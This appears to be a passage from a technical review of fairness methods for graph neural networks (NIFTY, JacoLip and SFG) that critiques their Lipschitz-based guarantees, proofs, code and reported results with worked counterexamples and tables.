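NIFTY reduced unfairness by 92% and instability by 61% on average across the three graphs and five architectures, and both fell in all 15 combinations. The parity gap fell in 13 of the 15, although NIFTY doesn't train for it.

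On the bail graph, three of the five architectures lost between 5 and 10 points of AUROC with NIFTY, contrary to Agarwal and colleagues' claim that it doesn't sacrifice predictive performance. On the German graph, a model can get a high F1 score without distinguishing good risks from bad. In the original data, 700 of the 1,000 clients are good risks, so a model that calls everyone a good risk has an F1 score of about 82%, with no unfairness or instability. One NIFTY network had an F1 score of 82.8%, unfairness of 0.08%, instability of 1.8% and a parity gap of 4.4 points. It may have given nearly everyone the same label, although its AUROC of 69.5% shows that its output scores still contained useful information.

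The best evidence for a link between stability and counterfactual fairness comes from RobustGCN, a competing method designed only for stability. Its unfairness on the bail graph was 2.6%, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary network. A network that responds less to its features in general will also tend to respond less to the sensitive one. RobustGCN's instability was about the same as NIFTY's, and its AUROC was 87.3%, almost six points higher than NIFTY's.

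Agarwal and colleagues also tested NIFTY's two parts separately on the bail graph. The agreement loss alone reduced unfairness to 1.6% with an AUROC of 84.8%. Normalisation alone reduced it to 2.6% with an AUROC of 80.0%. Using both reduced it to 0.8%, but the results varied so much between runs that the advantage over the agreement loss alone is uncertain. Most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from the normalisation.

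The unfairness score has a serious limitation, because a network that never receives the sensitive attribute always scores 0. Deleting the gender column would produce a perfect result even if the other features and the edges reveal gender. The usual definition of counterfactual fairness, from 2017, is stricter because it relies on a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else. If discrimination has lowered women's incomes, for example, changing an applicant's gender also changes the applicant's income. NIFTY changes only the recorded attribute, so a defendant in the bail graph keeps the same neighbours after the change, even though edges in that graph depend partly on demographic similarity.

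### JacoLip: a penalty on derivatives

*Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness* (Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi, 2024) introduces JacoLip, a method that penalises a model's sensitivity to its inputs without using a sensitive attribute. JacoLip uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. An entry of 3 means that a tiny increase in one input raises the corresponding output by about three times as much.

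Their theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant of an L-layer network with ReLU by

the largest value over all nodes j of (F₁·J₁(j)) · (F₂·J₂(j)) ··· (F_L·J_L(j)).

F_l is the number of outputs per node in layer l, and J_l(j) is the largest Euclidean length among the rows of the layer's Jacobian for node j. The formula is looser than necessary. A vector with F entries is at most √F times as long as the absolute value of its largest entry, so √F_l could replace F_l. The network used on the ACM citation graph has layers with 16 and 9 outputs, so the current factors multiply to 144, while their square roots would multiply to 12.

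A more serious problem is that the proof divides the change in a node's output by the change in the same node's features. If only a neighbour's features change, the denominator is zero. Jia and Zhang called the quantity in the theorem a global Lipschitz constant in the 2023 preprint, but in the published version they call it a "cumulative Lipschitz bound" and describe the computation as local in the appendix.

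JacoLip doesn't use the layerwise product in training. It treats the network as a single function and calculates one number:

1. For each node, find the derivatives of its outputs with respect to its own features.
2. Compute the length of each row of this matrix, which gives one number per output.
3. Combine a node's numbers into one by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.
4. Take the largest result over all nodes.

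Suppose a node has two features and two outputs. The first output has derivatives 3 and 4 with respect to the features, and the second has derivatives 0 and 12. These two rows of derivatives have lengths 5 and 12, so the node's result is √(25 + 144) = 13. JacoLip multiplies the largest result among the nodes by a weight μ and adds the product to the classification loss.

### Why the penalty is not a Lipschitz bound

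The penalty ignores how a node's output depends on its neighbours' features. Suppose a graph has two connected nodes, and the network outputs each node's feature at the other node. Each output has derivative 0 with respect to the node's own feature, so the penalty is 0. But changing one node's feature changes the other node's output by the same amount, and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The penalty also measures sensitivity only at the training inputs. A derivative describes the effect of tiny changes at one point, but a Lipschitz bound must hold between any two points. For example, the function ReLU(1,000·(x − 1)) has derivative 0 at x = 0.99 but rises by 10 between x = 1.01 and x = 1.02. The penalty doesn't cover changes to edges either.

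Jia and colleagues argue for own-feature derivatives on the grounds that derivatives with respect to every other node would take too much computation. They also argue that individual fairness concerns nearby nodes, and that the difference between two such nodes can be treated as a small perturbation. But two people in a graph usually differ in their neighbours as well as their features. Different neighbours can give them very different outputs even if their features are identical, and limiting own-feature derivatives doesn't prevent this.

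The code printed in the paper computes yet another quantity, because it sums each output over all nodes before taking derivatives. This includes effects on neighbours, but effects with opposite signs can cancel. For example, if two connected nodes have outputs x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, the sum is always 0, so the code gives a penalty of 0. The own-feature formula gives 1, and the true Lipschitz constant is 2.

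SGC, the simplified graph convolutional network, applies the graph matrix several times and then multiplies by one weight matrix W, so its class scores have the same derivatives for every input. Under either the formula or the code, the penalty equals a constant for the graph times the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. Penalising the size of the weights this way is a standard technique against overfitting.

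On a Facebook graph, the penalty increased the time per training step only from 0.284 to 0.297 seconds. Jia and colleagues attribute the small increase to avoiding second derivatives, but training needs second derivatives to calculate how a penalty on derivatives changes with the weights. The printed code keeps the information needed to compute them. Without that information, the penalty would be treated as a constant and have no effect on training.

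### A small constant does not preserve rankings

JacoLip aims for the same ranking-based fairness as REDRESS. Jia and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constraint promotes this kind of fairness. They describe the ranking loss as proportional to a loss that compares two nodes' outputs, but don't derive this relation.

It doesn't hold in general. As a counterexample, let i = (0, 0), j = (1, 0) and k = (0, 2), and let f return the first coordinate.

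| Comparison | Input distance | Output distance |
|---|---|---|
| i and j | 1 | 1 |
| i and k | 2 | 0 |

The point j is closer to i than k is in the input, but k is closer in the output, even though f has a Lipschitz constant of only 1. Multiplying f by 0.01 reduces the constant to 0.01, but the ranking is still wrong because the output distances from i are 0.01 for j and 0 for k. A function that multiplies every input by 1,000 has a constant of 1,000 but preserves every ranking.

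Bounding a network's distortion by C/c would guarantee that it ranks j ahead of k whenever k is more than C/c times as far from i as j is. The function f has no such guarantee because it ignores the second coordinate.

### JacoLip's results

Jia and colleagues tested JacoLip on six graphs, with and without REDRESS's ranking loss. The other baselines were InFoRM's penalty and PFR, which they applied to the node features. The table shows the results for a graph convolutional network when similarity between nodes is based on their features. The first number is accuracy for the first three graphs, which are used for node classification, and AUROC for the last three, which are used for edge prediction. The second number is NDCG@10.

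| Graph | Ordinary | InFoRM | PFR | REDRESS | JacoLip | JacoLip and REDRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 72.5 / 47.3 | 68.0 / 39.8 | 67.9 / 31.2 | 71.8 / 49.1 | 72.4 / 49.8 | 71.9 / 53.6 |
| Co-authors, computer science | 90.6 / 50.8 | 88.7 / 53.4 | 87.5 / 37.1 | 90.7 / 55.0 | 90.7 / 55.4 | 90.6 / 68.2 |
| Co-authors, physics | 94.8 / 34.8 | 89.3 / 31.3 | 89.7 / 24.2 | 94.6 / 43.6 | 94.6 / 37.3 | 94.5 / 49.4 |
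| BlogCatalog | 85.9 / 16.7 | 79.9 / 15.6 | 84.3 / 16.4 | 86.5 / 17.7 | 86.5 / 17.7 | 85.9 / 18.0 |
| Flickr | 92.2 / 13.1 | 91.4 / 12.0 | 91.9 / 12.9 | 91.4 / 13.6 | 92.8 / 13.7 | 92.5 / 14.4 |
| Facebook | 95.6 / 23.1 | 90.3 / 23.2 | 87.1 / 21.8 | 96.5 / 29.6 | 96.2 / 29.5 | 96.1 / 30.1 |

There are 24 comparisons when a second architecture for each graph and structural similarity are included. JacoLip alone had a higher NDCG@10 than the ordinary network in all of them, but beat REDRESS in only eight. Adding JacoLip to REDRESS raised the score in 23. With structural similarity, for example, the combination scored 31.8 on the computer science graph, compared with 18.3 for the ordinary network and 21.3 for REDRESS alone.

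### What could explain the gains

If limiting sensitivity were enough to preserve rankings, a stronger penalty should improve them. Jia and colleagues varied the penalty weight μ on the computer science graph. The accuracies below are from the runs with feature similarity.

| μ | Accuracy | NDCG@10, features | NDCG@10, structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.6 | 50.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.1 | 60.2 | 37.7 | 4.1 |
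| 0.01 | 90.0 | 49.0 | 10.7 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 63.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.0001 | 90.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| 0.00001 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 26.8 |
| 0.000001 | 90.2 | 66.3 | 19.4 |

The two strongest penalties made the rankings worse than the ordinary network's. At μ = 0.01, accuracy had hardly fallen, so the rankings didn't get worse just because the network had stopped working.

Jia and colleagues write that the scores approach those of the original model as the penalty's weight, μ, falls, but with feature similarity the score is still 66.3 when μ is one millionth. The rows with a penalty apparently include REDRESS's ranking loss, because the scores at μ = 0.0001 nearly match those of the combined method. But REDRESS alone scored only 55.0, and a penalty with almost no weight is unlikely to account for the other 11 points. With structural similarity, the score does fall to about the level of REDRESS alone,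 so the penalty itself may have helped there.

Differences in training setup could explain part of the gain. The ordinary network's scores on ACM, physics, BlogCatalog and Flickr are the same as those Dong and colleagues published with REDRESS in 2021, which suggests that Jia and colleagues reused those scores instead of training the baselines again. They followed the earlier settings, but small differences in software or training can still affect results.

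Another plausible explanation is less overfitting. On ACM with feature similarity, JacoLip raised SGC's accuracy from 68.4% to 73.8% and its NDCG@10 from 55.8 to 62.0. JacoLip's penalty on SGC is itself a weight penalty, so an ordinary weight penalty could have the same effect. Comparing JacoLip with a carefully tuned weight penalty under identical training conditions would test this explanation.

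A comparison with a genuine bound also suggests that the Lipschitz constant isn't what matters. Jia and colleagues adapted a 2022 method that computes local Lipschitz bounds for ordinary neural networks, and applied it to a graph autoencoder on the Facebook graph. With feature similarity, the adapted method scored 27.40 on NDCG@10, close to JacoLip's 27.44. With structural similarity, it scored 22.9, below both JacoLip (30.9) and the unmodified network (27.0). Jia and colleagues write that a tight bound is not their main concern.

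### SFG: stabilising adversarial training

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint*, use a Lipschitz bound for a different purpose in their method, SFG, which is to improve adversarial training for fairness between groups. In this training, one part of the model learns masks that hide features related to the sensitive attribute, while an adversary tries to recover the attribute from what remains. *FairGSE* (2025) lists FairVGNN (2022) as an example of such masking.

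The masks change during training, so the network keeps receiving different versions of the same features, and its accuracy and fairness can swing from one step to the next. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a new mask can change the representations. Suppose a mask hides a feature that has value 1 for 100 nodes. The feature matrix changes by √100 = 10, so the representations of a network with constant 2 change by at most 20 in total.

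In the slides for *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint*, each layer contributes a matrix M = W₀ + h·W₁, where W₀ and W₁ are weights and h is a scaling factor. Apart from a constant factor, the bound is the norm of the product of these matrices, which can be tighter than the product of their norms. If one layer multiplies two features by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3, the product of the norms is 9. Together, the layers multiply both features by 0.3, so the norm of the product is 0.3.

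With ReLU between the layers, this tighter number, the norm of the product, is a valid bound only under an extra condition. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the norm of the product is 0 because the two terms cancel without ReLU. Requiring all weights to be non-negative is one way to prevent this cancellation.

SFG updates one block of weights at a time while keeping the bound below a chosen limit. Each update takes a step to reduce the loss on a sample of the data. The step uses a subgradient, which replaces the gradient where a function has a kink. If the new weights put the bound above the limit, SFG projects them, which means moving them to the nearest weights that satisfy the limit.

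An example with two layers of one weight each shows why it helps to update layers separately. Suppose the product of the weights can be at most 6 in absolute value. The pairs (6, 1) and (1, 6) both satisfy this limit, but their midpoint, (3.5, 3.5), has a product of 12.25. The allowed region is therefore not convex, which makes projection onto it difficult. If the second weight stays fixed at 3, the first can be anything from −2 to 2, so a step that takes it to 2.4 can be corrected simply by moving it back to 2.

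SFG also changes the training loss. For each masked version of the features, it subtracts a threshold η from every node's loss and sets negative results to zero. It squares the remaining excesses, averages them, takes the square root and combines the result with η. If four nodes have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 and η is 0.5, only the last two affect the network's weights. A loss of this form protects against the worst case among a range of possible node weightings, called an uncertainty set. Chen and colleagues explain that it stabilises training by dropping nodes that the network overfits when trained for fairness.

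In reported experiments on three real-world datasets, SFG was stable and outperformed other adversarial methods in both fairness and predictive performance. These results support using a Lipschitz constraint as a training aid, although the changed loss may account for part of the improvement.

Stability and group fairness are separate properties. The earlier score, which equals half of a protected attribute, has a small Lipschitz constant, but its averages for the two groups differ by 0.5. A Lipschitz constant K does limit the gap between the groups' average scores if the groups are similar. For example, if the members of two equally large groups can be paired so that paired people are 0.1 apart on average, the average scores differ by at most 0.1·K. For a graph network, that distance must account for people's neighbourhoods as well as their features.

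Small gaps between groups don't guarantee good decisions either. A network that predicts default for every borrower treats both groups alike, but it wrongly flags everyone who would have repaid. *FairGSE* aims to avoid such high false positive rates in fairness-aware graph networks.

### Guarantees and measurements

None of the three evaluations reports the ratio that Dwork and colleagues' condition limits, the distance between two people's outputs divided by the distance between the people for the task. Given a task-specific distance, researchers could calculate the largest ratio over all pairs in the data from existing predictions. This would show the worst treatment of any pair in the data, though not the Lipschitz constant itself.

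| Method | Guaranteed by theorem | Shown only by experiment | Fairness measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIFTY | Equal predictions if the two representations are exactly equal | Fewer predictions change after noise or a flipped attribute | Counterfactual fairness and gaps between groups |
| JacoLip | No valid limit on the response to neighbours, and no guarantee for rankings | Higher NDCG@10, usually at similar accuracy | Ranking-based individual fairness |
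| SFG | A limit on the response to changing masks, if the weights rule out cancellation | More stable training, with better fairness and accuracy than other adversarial methods | Group fairness |
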